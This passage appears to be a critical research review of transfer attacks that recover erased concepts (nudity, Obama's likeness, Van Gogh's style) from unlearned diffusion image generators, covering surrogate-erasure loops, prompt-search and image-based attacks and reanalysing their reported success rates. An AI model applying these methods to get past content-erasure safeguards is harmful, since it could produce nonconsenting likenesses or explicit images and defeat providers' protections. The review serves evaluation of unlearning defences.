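The attacker collects some pictures of the concept. In each epoch, the attacker picks one at random, takes gradient steps on the embedding with the surrogate's weights fixed, and adds the result to a list of candidates. Every few epochs, the attacker holds the embedding fixed and takes gradient steps on the surrogate's weights until the embedding no longer brings back the concept. The next search continues from this disabled embedding, so it has to move away from it to succeed.

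Han and colleagues write the two moves as one min-max problem:

$$\min_z\; \max_\phi\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\phi(x_t, z, t)\big\|^2.$$

The attacker changes the embedding to lower the prediction error, while an imaginary opponent changes the surrogate to raise it. In the worst-case search of Wang and colleagues, the opponent could only shift weight among a fixed set of models, but this opponent can change the model itself. The prediction error has no upper limit, and the easiest way to raise it is to ruin the generator so that it can't draw anything. The attacker would then learn nothing about Obama from the search.

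They avoid this by giving the opponent a fixed destination. Let $\tilde\epsilon$ be some other noise prediction, at a distance of at least $d > 0$ from the true noise $\epsilon$. By the triangle inequality,

$$\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\phi(x_t, z, t)\big\| \;\ge\; \|\epsilon - \tilde\epsilon\| - \big\|\epsilon_\phi(x_t, z, t) - \tilde\epsilon\big\| \;\ge\; d - \big\|\epsilon_\phi(x_t, z, t) - \tilde\epsilon\big\|.$$

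For example, if $\tilde\epsilon$ is 5 units from the true noise and the surrogate's prediction is within 1 unit of $\tilde\epsilon$, the prediction's error must be at least 4. So the opponent can minimize the distance to $\tilde\epsilon$ instead of maximizing the error. That distance can't fall below zero, so the opponent gains nothing by changing the model further once the prediction reaches $\tilde\epsilon$.

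For $\tilde\epsilon$ they choose the original model's prediction for the neutral prompt "a photo of", with no embedding after it. Write $n$ for this prompt and $\phi_0$ for the original weights. The erasing step becomes

$$\min_\phi\; \big\|\epsilon_\phi(x_t, z, t) - \epsilon_{\phi_0}(x_t, n, t)\big\|^2.$$

A surrogate that solves this treats the embedding as if it added nothing to the prompt, so its error rises only to that of the neutral prompt. Han and colleagues don't prove that the neutral prediction stays a distance $d$ from the true noise. When there is little noise and the picture is still easy to see, even a neutral prompt probably gives a fairly good prediction, so the guaranteed error may be small. This weakens the link to the original min-max problem, although the step can still disable the embedding.

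The formula requires a second copy of the generator in memory, with the original weights. To save space, Han and colleagues use the current surrogate for both predictions:

$$\min_\phi\; \big\|\epsilon_\phi(x_t, z, t) - \mathrm{sg}\big[\epsilon_\phi(x_t, n, t)\big]\big\|^2.$$

Here $\mathrm{sg}$ ("stop gradient") means the program treats the neutral prediction as a constant when it computes the update. Without the stop gradient, the surrogate could also reduce the loss by changing what it generates for "a photo of". The two predictions still come from the same weights, so the neutral one can drift over many rounds. Han and colleagues assume it stays close to the original.

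This erasing step resembles Concept Ablation with the neutral prompt as the anchor, but it works on an embedding and doesn't require anyone to choose a broader concept.

### One surrogate after another

Sarwar and colleagues cite this attack for their averaged surrogate term, but Han and colleagues don't average over models. The loop produces a chain,

$$\phi_0 \to z_1 \to \phi_1 \to z_2 \to \phi_2 \to \cdots,$$

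in which the attacker learns each embedding on the latest surrogate and then erases it to make the next one. Only one surrogate exists at any time, which keeps the memory cost low.

Each surrogate in the chain inherits almost everything from the one before, and all of them come from the same generator, so the chain isn't a sample of what developers might have done. Han and colleagues' attacker doesn't guess the developer's method and relies instead on the more general hope that an embedding that is hard to erase in one way is hard to erase in others.

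The objective doesn't require an embedding found late in the search to work on earlier surrogates, since the attacker never goes back to them. The reported embeddings usually did work on the first surrogate, the unaltered Stable Diffusion. On that model, embeddings for five other public figures produced a recognizable likeness in 82.5% to 99.5% of images.

### Results on four erasure methods

Han and colleagues targeted four sets of generators, made by applying UCE, ESD, FMN and CA to Stable Diffusion v1.4. For each concept, they used a suitable detector, such as a celebrity detector for faces and an ImageNet classifier for English Springer spaniels. Each cell below gives the no-attack baseline followed by the transfer rate, both as percentages of images.

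| Concept | UCE | ESD | FMN | CA | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog | 0 → 96 | 16 → 98 | 65 → 84 | 12 → 100 | 23.3 → 94.5 |
| English Springer | 1 → 47 | 0 → 13 | 69 → 90 | 1 → 21 | 17.8 → 42.8 |
| Van Gogh's style | 0 → 38 | 0 → 34 | 0 → 54 | 0 → 55 | 0 → 45.3 |
| Nudity | 0 → 41.8 | 10.4 → 72.4 | 56 → 87.3 | 2.2 → 58.2 | 17.2 → 64.9 |
| Barack Obama | 0 → 39 | 0 → 32 | 0 → 81 | 0 → 70 | 0 → 55.5 |

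The attack raised the rate in all twenty cases. Some of the averages need careful interpretation, though, because FMN had barely erased three of the concepts. For example, it still drew an English Springer 69% of the time without the attack. Excluding FMN lowers the breed's average under attack from 42.8% to 27.0%, but nearly all of the remaining rate comes from the attack, since the baseline without FMN is only 0.7%.

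The same erasure method can also be applied more or less thoroughly. Pham and colleagues adjusted FMN's training until the erasure looked effective, and their version generated no English Springers, either from plain prompts or under concept inversion. Han and colleagues' version, trained for 50 steps, generated them in 92% of images under white-box concept inversion.

Han and colleagues don't state how many images each rate is based on. Most of the rates in the table are whole numbers, which would fit 100 images per target. With 100 images, the random starting noise alone gives a rate of 39% a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Running the search again would also produce a different embedding and perhaps a noticeably different rate.

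The five further public figures were Emma Watson, Brad Pitt, Angelina Jolie, Tom Cruise and Hillary Clinton. Their individual rates average 70.9% on UCE, 63.3% on ESD, 63.7% on FMN and 84.1% on CA. The averages printed in the paper differ by a few points and seem to include another row. The lowest rate was 23%, for Cruise on FMN, and the highest was 99%, for Jolie on CA. The baseline never exceeded 3%.

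Embeddings for Monet's style transferred much less often, at rates between 9% and 29%. Part of the problem was the embedding itself, which produced a recognizable Monet in only 50% of images on the unaltered generator, while a plain request succeeded every time. A transfer rate can therefore be low because the attacker learned a poor embedding, even if the target model has kept the style.

### Comparison with other attacks

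Han and colleagues also tried two attacks that search for words, Ring-A-Bell and UnlearnDiff. UnlearnDiff uses the target's gradients to choose a few tokens to put in front of the prompt. Both attacks had some success with dogs and nudity. For Obama, Ring-A-Bell never succeeded, and UnlearnDiff succeeded at most 1% of the time, even with white-box access.

Concept inversion is a closer comparison because it also learns an embedding. An attacker can fit the embedding to one unlearned generator and try it on the other three. The appendix gives the results for Obama, using each of the four generators in turn as the surrogate. White-box results are in italics.

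| Embedding learned on | UCE | ESD | FMN | CA | Average of all four | Average without the white-box result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UCE | *56* | 0 | 0 | 38 | 23.5 | 12.7 |
| ESD | 67 | *18* | 6 | 59 | 37.5 | 44.0 |
| FMN | 0 | 5 | *56* | 47 | 27.0 | 17.3 |
| CA | 10 | 0 | 0 | *41* | 12.8 | 3.3 |
| Repeatedly erased original | 39 | 32 | 81 | 70 | 55.5 | 55.5 |

The paper's main table shows only the versions of concept inversion fitted to FMN and CA, and its averages include the white-box result, which usually raises them. For the version fitted to FMN, the average falls from 27.0% to 17.3% when only transfers to other models are counted. On the same three targets, the repeatedly erased surrogate averages 47.0%.

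The version fitted to ESD comes closer to Han and colleagues' attack. Its true transfers average 44.0%, against 63.3% for theirs on the same targets, and on UCE it does better than theirs, at 67% to 39%. So an attacker with a single ordinary unlearned surrogate can sometimes do quite well, but the result depends heavily on which surrogate they pick, and picking CA would have yielded almost nothing.

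With broad objects the loop hardly matters. For cars, Han and colleagues' attack averaged 97.0% and concept inversion fitted to FMN averaged 96.5%.

The white-box results for Obama are oddly low. An attacker who can use the target's gradients should in principle do at least as well as one who can't, yet the transferred embedding did better than the white-box one on ESD, FMN and CA. With concept inversion, Pham and colleagues recovered two actors from their own ESD models about 60% of the time, while Han and colleagues recovered Obama 18% of the time. The two experiments used different people and ESD variants. Han and colleagues also used a learning rate of 0.1, twenty times that of Pham and colleagues, and don't say how many steps they ran for either attack. Their lead over concept inversion might therefore have been smaller if they had tuned that baseline better.

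### The ablation and the choice of embedding

To test whether the erasing step helps, Han and colleagues searched for one person's likeness on the original generator, both with and without erasing. Every 200 epochs, they fed the current embedding to the unlearned models and recorded the average score from the celebrity detector. Without erasing, the embeddings restored the likeness poorly on every target except CA. With erasing, the scores gradually rose. This is good evidence, at least for this one likeness, that erasing has an effect that a longer search without it doesn't. The comparison doesn't test the explanation about distance from the concept's name.

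The ablation also raises the question of which embeddings produced the main results. The loop returns a list of candidates, "among which lies the transferable one", as Han and colleagues put it. An attacker has to pick one, but neither the paper nor its appendix gives a rule for this or says whether the same embedding produced all four rates for a concept.

The attacker could choose an embedding without testing the candidates on the targets. They could fix the number of rounds in advance and take the last embedding, or erase the concept from another copy of Stable Diffusion and take the candidate that does best there. If Han and colleagues instead picked the candidate that scored best on the targets, the attack was a short query attack, and the reported rates are too high for an attacker with a single attempt.

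Suppose someone tests 20 candidates on 100 images each, and every candidate has a true success rate of 40%. The best would score about 49% on average through luck alone. The real effect could be larger because the candidates aren't equally good. The ablation shows that their scores change a lot during the search. Han and colleagues may have used a sound rule and left it out of the paper, and their published code might show it. But as described, the experiment doesn't establish that an attacker could have found the successful embedding without using the targets.

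### Whether the embedding supplies the likeness

The attack's success doesn't prove Han and colleagues' claim that the visual content survives erasure, because textual inversion was designed to add concepts. Gal and colleagues used it with a few pictures to make a frozen generator draw users' own toys, mugs and teapots, including fine details that written captions missed. A set of photographs of Obama might likewise be enough to introduce his face, even if erasure had removed it.

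Faces are a particularly difficult case because a generator that had perfectly unlearned one person could still draw faces in general, with all their variations in shape, skin and hair. An embedding for Stable Diffusion v1.4 has 768 numbers, which may be enough to specify Obama's face among those the model can already draw, without recovering any memory of him.

Pham and colleagues saw this problem and ran two checks on textual inversion. They first tried it with four film characters. Searches of LAION-5B, a public collection of captioned web images, found many pictures of Sonic and Miles Morales, few of Gwen Stacy, and none of Spiderman 2099, whose film came out after the collection. Textual inversion worked much worse for Gwen Stacy and Spiderman 2099. They then tried it on the pair of digit generators, one of which had been trained without zeros. Textual inversion again worked worse for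 the missing digit.

Both checks suggest that prior knowledge helps. But Pham and colleagues show the results as sample images, without rates, and an embedding could still supply a good part of a concept even if the results are "worse". Neither check involved a real person's face or an embedding prepared on a different model.

A control for Han and colleagues' attack would be to retrain Stable Diffusion v1.4 from scratch on the same data without any pictures of Obama, then apply the finished embedding to it unchanged. If this model also drew Obama about half the time, the embedding would be supplying the likeness, and the 55.5% would be little evidence of what the unlearned models had kept.

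A failure on the control would be harder to interpret, because separately trained generators may respond differently to the same embedding. To rule out that explanation, the tester would need a second retrained model whose training data included pictures of Obama. If the embedding worked on that model and failed on the control, the difference would have to come from those pictures. Strictly speaking, the text encoder would need retraining too, since it was also trained on captioned pictures.

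Retraining Stable Diffusion twice takes a lot of compute. A test that needs less would use someone whose picture appears nowhere in the training data. The tester would run the same loop on photographs of this person and try the result on the four unlearned models, with a face matcher in place of the celebrity detector. The models never learned this person's likeness, so any success would show how much of it the embedding can supply.

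Han and colleagues didn't run a control model or this less demanding kind of test, and their results fit both explanations. The word-based attacks almost never recovered Obama, which could mean that words can't reach what erasure missed, or that a few words can't describe a face precisely enough. The embeddings that concept inversion learned on UCE and CA failed completely on some of the other models, so learning an embedding from photographs doesn't guarantee a likeness on every model related to Stable Diffusion. But an embedding could well describe a face in a way that only one model can use.

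The loop could make the problem worse. Each erasure removes one way the surrogate can turn an embedding into Obama's face. If the erasures add up, the surrogate comes to resemble a model that never learned him, and the search becomes more likely to find embeddings that contain the likeness themselves. The effect may be small, because the erasing loss targets only the current embedding and could leave the rest of the surrogate's knowledge of Obama intact. Running the control on early and late embeddings would show whether the problem gets worse as the loop runs.

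*TINA+* (2026) raises a similar doubt about attacks that work backwards from a picture to the starting noise that would generate it. It warns that even a random diffusion model can then produce something that looks like the concept. However, the starting noise for Stable Diffusion v1.4 normally has 16,384 numbers, so it can hold much more of a picture than one embedding can. *PROBE* (2026), which tests erased video generators with learned embeddings, warns that an embedding may capture things that tend to appear alongside the concept instead of the concept itself. That matters less for a face detector than for a classifier of painting styles, which might respond to a typical subject or palette.

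### Conditions of the attack and later tests

The surrogate and all four targets started from the same weights, which probably makes transfer much easier. The tests don't show whether the embedding would work on a generator that started from different weights.

The attacker also needs a way to enter the embedding into the target model. Anyone who has downloaded the model's weights can do this, but they could also run a white-box attack instead. The attack is most useful against a service that hides its weights but lets customers upload learned embeddings. Such a service is plausible because, as Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) note in *M-ErasureBench*, users often rely on these embeddings for personalized pictures.

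No later study appears to have repeated the full loop. Weng and colleagues come closest. They learn embeddings by plain textual inversion on the standard Stable Diffusion v1.4 and apply them to versions erased with ESD, UCE and Receler, a method that trains the model against adversarial prompts. In a variant, they first add random noise to the reference picture. They test the ten broad classes of a standard image collection, such as airplanes, and conclude that erasure largely fails against learned embeddings. However, they don't erase the surrogate during the search or test narrow concepts such as celebrities, so their results don't show whether Han and colleagues' loop improves transfer for those concepts.

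Three other recent evaluations use different attacks, and none includes the repeatedly erased surrogate. *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) and *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* (2026) both include concept inversion, and the first fits a new embedding to each erased model. *No Concept Escapes the Audit* (2026) uses three attacks that search for prompts.

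Han and colleagues also tested only older erasure methods (UCE, ESD, FMN and CA), and their transfer rates may not carry over to more resistant ones. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) found that UCE and a variant of ESD remained highly vulnerable to white-box textual inversion, while three other methods, including one based on task vectors, mostly resisted it. *Concept Score Relearning* (Tae, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies erasure on a newer generator, FLUX.1-dev, which replaces Stable Diffusion's denoiser with a different type of network, but its attack retrains the erased model's weights. It is still unknown whether an embedding from a repeatedly erased FLUX would transfer to other unlearned versions of it.

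## Prompts and images that transfer between unlearned image generators

Han and colleagues' embedding works only on a target model that accepts raw numbers as input and shares the surrogate's text encoder. Attacks that use words have neither requirement. For example, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2 have different text encoders but accept the same sentence. Many generators also accept an image along with the text.

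Several of these attacks are said to transfer. Some search without using the target model, while others run the whole search on it.

### An encoder in place of a generator

Ring-A-Bell, which Tsai and colleagues published in 2024, uses the smallest possible surrogate, a public text encoder $f$ with no image generator attached. The attacker writes $N$ pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "a village with a church" and "a village", and averages the differences between their encodings:

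$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[f(p_i^{+}) - f(p_i^{-})\big].$$

The result $d$ is a direction that stands for the concept. The attacker then takes a starting prompt $p_0$ and looks for words $p$ whose encoding is close to that of $p_0$ with the concept added at strength $s$:

$$\min_p\; \big\|f(p) - [\,f(p_0) + s\,d\,]\big\|^2.$$

The surrogate's score in the attack objective is the negative of this distance. A genetic algorithm searches for the words without generating any images. *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Models via In-Context Experience Replay* (Chin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a full run goes through about 450,000 candidates for each starting prompt.

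ESD and UCE leave the encoder unchanged, which helps the attacker but also limits the attack. If the search found words with the same encoding as a plain request for the concept, the erased denoiser would process them identically and would not draw the concept. The attack can do better than a plain request only where its encodings differ from the ones that erasure covered, for instance because a large $s$ expresses the concept more strongly than ordinary wording does.

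Chin and colleagues tried 95 published Ring-A-Bell prompts for nudity on six protected generators, all based on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The prompts succeeded 26.3% of the time on SLD-MAX, 25.3% on SAFREE, 21.1% on RECE, 11.6% on ESD, 2.1% on AdvUnlearn and never on Receler. These rates measure transfer, since the search that produced the prompts used none of the six generators. AdvUnlearn retrains the text encoder, so the attacker's public copy no longer matches the target's. This mismatch doesn't explain why the prompts failed on Receler, which adds small eraser modules and trains them against adversarial prompts.

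*ReLAPSe* (Kolton, Marzol and colleagues, 2026) reprints another team's results, in which Ring-A-Bell recovered nudity from ESD 49.2% of the time. Chin and colleagues' figure of 11.6% is lower partly because they also required the picture to resemble the one that the original prompt produced. In the reprinted results, Ring-A-Bell did worse than a plain request when ESD had erased churches, producing a church 2% of the time compared with 14%.

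### Words fitted to one unlearned model

UnlearnDiffAtk, which Han and colleagues call UnlearnDiff, works on the unlearned model itself. In *To Generate or Not?* (2023), Zhang, Jia and colleagues start from the observation that an image generator can also classify pictures. For a picture $x$ of the forgotten concept and a prompt $p$, they use the noise-prediction error from textual inversion:

$$E_\theta(p) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, p, t)\big\|^2.$$

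A prompt that describes the picture well gives a low error. If all prompts are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule turns the errors into probabilities:

$$P_\theta(p \mid x) = \frac{e^{-E_\theta(p)}}{\sum_j e^{-E_\theta(p_j)}}.$$

The attacker wants a prompt that the unlearned model would give high probability for the picture. Zhang and colleagues simplify this problem with an upper bound, but a shorter argument is that if the competing prompts stay fixed, lowering $E_\theta(p)$ always raises the probability, so the attacker can minimize $E_\theta(p)$ directly.

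The search is thus textual inversion, except that the solution must consist of words. The attacker places three to five tokens in front of the original prompt, adjusts their embeddings by gradient descent and maps the result back to tokens in the vocabulary. The picture $x$ can come from anywhere. When Zhang and colleagues attacked an ESD model based on Stable Diffusion 1.4, pictures generated by version 2.1 worked about as well as those from 1.4 (73.9% against 76.1% for nudity). Version 2.1 only supplies an example picture and the search still uses the target's gradients, so version 2.1 isn't a surrogate.

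P4D, an earlier attack used for comparison, also involves a second model, the original one before unlearning. It looks for a prompt that makes the unlearned model predict the same noise as the original does for a plain request. The attack still needs the unlearned model's weights.

So both are white-box attacks, and any evidence of transfer has to come from trying the finished prompts on other models. Zhang and colleagues report such a test in an appendix. They prepared prompts for nudity on the ESD model and applied them to Stable Diffusion 1.4, 2.0 and 2.1 and to FMN models made from each. The prompts worked less well on unaltered versions 2.0 and 2.1 than on 1.4, and worst on 2.0. The following rates are percentages.

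| Target | P4D prompts | UnlearnDiffAtk prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 46.02 | 54.87 |
| FMN on 1.4 | 83.80 | 81.69 |
| FMN on 2.0 | 40.84 | 39.44 |
| FMN on 2.1 | 47.18 | 49.30 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that UnlearnDiffAtk usually transfers better than P4D. But P4D transfers better on two of the three FMN models, and the two attacks differ by about two points on each of the three.

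The rates for FMN on version 1.4 are higher than the 76.05% that UnlearnDiffAtk reached on the ESD model it was fitted to, but FMN had hardly suppressed nudity in the first place. Kolton and colleagues list a no-attack baseline of 88.03% for FMN, on what seem to be the same 142 prompts. If that baseline applies to this FMN model, the transferred tokens did slightly worse than no tokens.

The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 filtered sexual images out of its training data, so the FMN model based on it serves as a rough control. The transferred prompts still succeeded on this model about 40% of the time. Without a baseline for plain requests to the same model, we can't tell how much of that came from the attack, from nudity the filter missed, or from false alarms by the detector.

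The percentages for FMN and Stable Diffusion 2.1 also seem to have different denominators. The FMN percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 142 prompts, and the 2.1 percentages to whole numbers out of 113. ESD had produced nudity from 29 of the 142 prompts without any attack, which leaves 113. So the 2.1 rates probably exclude those 29 prompts, and the FMN rates include them.

### Reading a transfer matrix

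Tests with a single source model can't show whether a transfer rate depends on the source, the target or the combination. Chin and colleagues tested every combination of four models, using prompts from their attack, ICER.

ICER uses a small language model to reword a prompt that has failed, giving it three earlier rewordings as examples. The attacker sends the new wording to the protected generator, checks the pictures and adds successful rewordings to the pool of examples. To choose examples, ICER records how often each one has helped, draws a random number for each from a probability distribution based on that record, and takes the three with the highest numbers. It therefore often picks examples with a good record but still tries untested ones. Because ICER queries the source model, it is a transfer attack only when its prompts are used on other models.

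ESD, Receler and AdvUnlearn all change the generator through training. SLD-MAX, the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion, leaves the weights unchanged and steers each image away from unsafe content during generation, so it isn't strictly an unlearned model.

The table's columns are the models on which ICER found the prompts, and the rows are the models on which Chin and colleagues tried them. Each cell gives the percentage for nudity, then for violence.

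| Tried on | Found on ESD | Found on SLD-MAX | Found on Receler | Found on AdvUnlearn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ESD | 100 / 100 | 45.76 / 58.91 | 39.68 / 62.79 | 34.09 / 40.24 |
| SLD-MAX | 53.67 / 40.99 | 100 / 100 | 49.60 / 44.96 | 45.45 / 34.15 |
| Receler | 32.33 / 48.45 | 30.61 / 51.94 | 100 / 100 | 25.00 / 35.37 |
| AdvUnlearn | 17.33 / 22.98 | 21.82 / 22.48 | 13.49 / 23.26 | 100 / 100 |
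| All four | 8.00 / 6.21 | 8.18 / 11.63 | 11.11 / 4.65 | 14.39 / 19.51 |

The diagonal is 100% because the matrix includes only prompts that worked on their source model. Each row shows how often prompts from each source worked on one target. SLD-MAX was the easiest target for nudity, with 45% to 54% of prompts from the other models working, and ESD was the easiest for violence, at 40% to 63%. AdvUnlearn was the hardest target for both. A model's resistance to transferred prompts therefore depends on the content as well as the protection method.

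Each column shows how well the prompts from one source transfer. In the bottom row, prompts from AdvUnlearn seem to transfer best, with 14.39% of its nudity prompts and 19.51% of its violence prompts working on all four models. Chin and colleagues infer that overcoming a stronger defence produces more robust attack patterns.

The rest of the AdvUnlearn column shows the opposite. Prompts found on AdvUnlearn transferred to each of the other three models less often than prompts from any other source, for both nudity and violence. The bottom row also favors AdvUnlearn for a reason unrelated to the quality of its prompts. To count as universal, a prompt found on ESD has to work on AdvUnlearn. Only 17.33% of the nudity prompts did, so their universal share can't be higher than that. Prompts found on AdvUnlearn already meet this requirement, which is the hardest one, and their universal share could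 have been as high as 25%.

### Successes or attempts

Suppose an attacker tries 200 prompts. Of these, 80 work on the source model, and 40 of those 80 also work on the target. The transfer rate is 50% if the denominator is the 80 prompts that worked on the source, and 20% if it is all 200.

The 50% is the probability that a prompt that works on the surrogate also works on the target. An attacker who wants to know how many usable prompts a day's work will produce needs the 20%. If another surrogate is harder to attack, so that only 20 of the 200 prompts work on it and 15 of those also work on the target, its transfer rate is higher, at 75% of successes, but the attacker ends up with 15 usable prompts instead of 40.

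Neither version of the rate covers the 120 prompts that failed on the first source. Some of them might work on the target, since the two models needn't have the same weaknesses. If 12 did, 52 of the 200 prompts (26%) would work on the target, but a tester who discarded the prompts that failed on the source would miss those 12.

The ICER matrix counts only prompts that succeeded on the source model. The table doesn't give the number of prompts in each column, but it can be inferred from the percentages, since each must come from a whole number of prompts. For nudity, the smallest totals that fit are 300, 330, 252 and 132. The last column compares the universal prompts with the 466 nudity prompts that the attack started from.

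| Found on | Prompts found | Worked on all four | Share of prompts found | Share of 466 starting prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ESD | 300 | 24 | 8.0% | 5.2% |
| SLD-MAX | 330 | 27 | 8.2% | 5.8% |
| Receler | 252 | 28 | 11.1% | 6.0% |
| AdvUnlearn | 132 | 19 | 14.4% | 4.1% |

AdvUnlearn has the highest share of the prompts found and the lowest share of the starting prompts. The totals are larger than the average number of successes in a single run, probably because Chin and colleagues pooled several runs, so the last column describes the yield across all of them. For violence, the same calculation gives 16 universal prompts from AdvUnlearn, 15 from SLD-MAX, 10 from ESD and 6 from Receler.

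Transfer rates can also differ between two directions when the counts are similar. Prompts found on ESD worked on AdvUnlearn 17.33% of the time (52 of 300), while prompts found on AdvUnlearn worked on ESD 34.09% of the time (45 of 132). Each direction produced about the same number of prompts that worked on both models, and the percentages differ mainly because AdvUnlearn yielded fewer prompts.

Chin and colleagues also tested 128 universal nudity prompts on two commercial services and report success rates of 35.58% for DALL·E 3 and 41.35% for Midjourney. No whole number of successes out of 128 gives either rate, but 37 and 43 successes out of 104 would. If the other 24 prompts failed, for instance because a filter blocked them, the rates would fall to 28.9% and 33.6%.

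### Retries, detectors and plain requests

Many studies allow the attack several tries. Chin and colleagues generate three pictures from each prompt and count a success if any of them is unsafe. This rule hides how often each prompt works. When they generated five pictures from each successful prompt, the prompts from other attacks mostly produced only one or two unsafe pictures, while ICER's more often produced three or more.

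Zhang and colleagues tested a random search on the ESD model, putting random tokens in front of nudity prompts and allowing 40 tries. This succeeded for 57.75% of the prompts, compared with 20.42% for plain requests and 76.05% for UnlearnDiffAtk. Repeated tries with random tokens therefore achieved about two thirds of UnlearnDiffAtk's gain over plain requests.

They also report 14.01% for changing only the random starting noise, but this can't be compared with the rate for new wording because it is an average over all tries, not the share of prompts for which at least one try worked. If every prompt had a 14% chance on each try, at least one of 40 tries would almost always succeed. In practice, a few easy prompts probably account for most of the 14%, so the share of prompts with at least one success would be lower than that calculation suggests.

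Retries can also make transfer look worse than it is, even when two models are equally vulnerable, if an attack checks its progress on the source model dozens of times but gets only one try on the target.

The measured success rate also depends on how strict the detector is. Chin and colleagues raised their nudity classifier's threshold from the usual 0.5 to 0.8 because the lower setting produced many false positives. To detect Van Gogh's style, Zhang and colleagues used a classifier with 129 styles. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on ESD 32% of the time when Van Gogh had to be the classifier's first choice, and 76% when he only had to be among the first three. The same change raised the baseline's success rate from 2% to 16%.

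Requiring the picture to match the attacker's original intention can change the results even more. Chin and colleagues compare the picture from the new prompt with the one from the original prompt and require a similarity of at least 0.7. ICER's success rate on ESD was 67.4% at a threshold of 0.5, 49.8% at 0.7 and 14.4% at 0.8. PEZ is another attack that finds words without using the image generator. Its success rate on one model fell from 72.8% to 9.9% under the similarity requirement, because most of its unsafe pictures didn't show what the original prompt described.

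Chin and colleagues started only from prompts that had failed on all the protected models, but a prompt can fail by chance, so the success rate without an attack may still be above zero. For example, a prompt with a 10% chance of succeeding per picture would usually fail a single-picture test and be kept. It would then succeed in 27% of tests with three new pictures, even without an attack. To measure this baseline properly, a tester would send the unaltered prompts to the target again, using the same detector and as many pictures as the attack gets.

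### An image as the prompt

*Image Can Bring Your Memory Back* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces RECALL, an attack that leaves the text prompt unchanged and alters an accompanying image. The attacker needs one reference picture of the forgotten concept, which can come from the internet. The attack starts from a blend of 25% reference picture and 75% random noise. The model's image encoder turns the reference into a list of numbers, $r$, and the blend into another, $z$.

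At each of up to 50 noise levels, the program adds noise to both and has the unlearned model predict the noise, with the original text $p$ as the prompt each time. It then changes $z$ to bring the two predictions closer together:

$$\min_z\; \big\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t, p, t) - \epsilon_\theta(r_t, p, t)\big\|^2.$$

The program also occasionally mixes a little of the reference back into $z$, and it stops as soon as the forgotten content reappears. It then decodes $z$ into an ordinary picture, which the attacker submits with the text.

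Every $\theta$ in this objective refers to the weights of the unlearned model under attack. Sarwar and colleagues cite RECALL for their surrogate term, but RECALL's objective contains no surrogate. Liu and colleagues assume white-box access and present not needing the original model as an advantage of the attack.

On one set of nudity prompts, RECALL succeeded 80.8% of the time on average across ten unlearning methods, compared with 63.9% for UnlearnDiffAtk, 27.7% for the text with an unoptimized image, and 24.3% for the text alone. These are white-box rates, each obtained with the weights of the model being attacked, so they don't measure transfer. The attack could also check for success as it ran.

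A finished RECALL image could in principle transfer, since it is a normal image file that any generator with an image input can read. A tester could measure this by preparing images on an ESD model, for example, and submitting them unchanged, with the same text, to a UCE model.

The test would need a control model even more than the word-based attacks do. If the program adds the same noise to $r$ and $z$, the objective reaches its minimum of zero when $z$ equals $r$, meaning that the attacker's image is the reference picture. The search therefore moves the image towards a picture that already shows the unlearned content, and a generator that takes an image as input tends to keep some of that image in its output. The low rate for an unoptimized image suggests that simple copying isn't the whole explanation. But a model that never learned the concept might also reproduce it from the optimized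 image. Such an image would then transfer to almost any generator, without showing that any of them had retained the concept.

### A language model that writes the prompts

ReLAPSe trains a language model to write attack prompts. Kolton and colleagues give it a request that the unlearned generator refuses to fulfil, and it proposes eight new wordings. The reward for a wording $p$ is the amount by which it helps the generator to predict the noise in a reference picture, compared with an empty prompt:

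$$R(p) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_{t_k}, t_k)\big\|^2 - \big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_{t_k}, p, t_k)\big\|^2\Big].$$

They average over $K = 12$ noise levels. UnlearnDiffAtk minimizes the second error, but here the attacker needs only its value, because the training changes the language model and not the prompt's embeddings. After each group of eight wordings, the training makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. The attacker therefore needs no gradients from the generator, but does need its noise predictions for chosen pictures, which an online service that returns only finished images doesn't provide.

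"Transferable" can mean two things in Kolton and colleagues' paper. A strategy transfers across prompts if the language model learns it on some requests and applies it to others on the same generator. It transfers across models if it also works on a generator that was not used in training.

Two versions of the attack are relevant to transfer across prompts. ReLAPSe-S trains separately on each request for up to 1,000 steps. ReLAPSe-M trains one language model on all the requests together, and that model then generates prompts without further search. The percentages below are for nudity. SalUn and ScissorHands are two other erasure methods.

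| Unlearned model | No attack | ReLAPSe-M (shared) | ReLAPSe-S (separate) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ESD | 20.42 | 95.77 | 100.00 |
| AdvUnlearn | 7.70 | 84.51 | 93.66 |
| UCE | 21.83 | 50.00 | 98.59 |
| SalUn | 1.41 | 7.04 | 58.45 |
| ScissorHands | 0.00 | 4.93 | 62.68 |

On ESD and AdvUnlearn, the shared language model did nearly as well as separate training, so similar rewordings must work for many requests. On SalUn and ScissorHands, it recovered almost nothing, although separate searches succeeded for more than half of the requests. What works on those two models seems to vary by request or to be too rare for the shared training to find.

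This is only indirect evidence of transfer across prompts. Kolton and colleagues trained the shared model on the entire dataset of target pictures, so the rates are probably for requests it was trained on. A stricter test would hold some requests out of training. They also sampled several prompts for each request and counted a success if any worked, which favours both versions over a single plain request.

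There is even less evidence of transfer across models. Kolton and colleagues list transferability across unlearned models among their contributions, but none of their results tables lists a source model and a different target model. Their high rates on eight unlearned models show that the training procedure works on many generators when it can collect rewards from each one, which an attacker facing a hidden generator can't do.

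The missing experiment could take two forms. A tester could train a language model with rewards from ESD and try its finished prompts on UCE, as in the ICER matrix. Or the tester could give the same language model new requests and try the resulting prompts on UCE, without further training. The second form would show whether the language model had learned something about unlearned generators in general or only about ESD.

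## Using the original language model to attack its unlearned version

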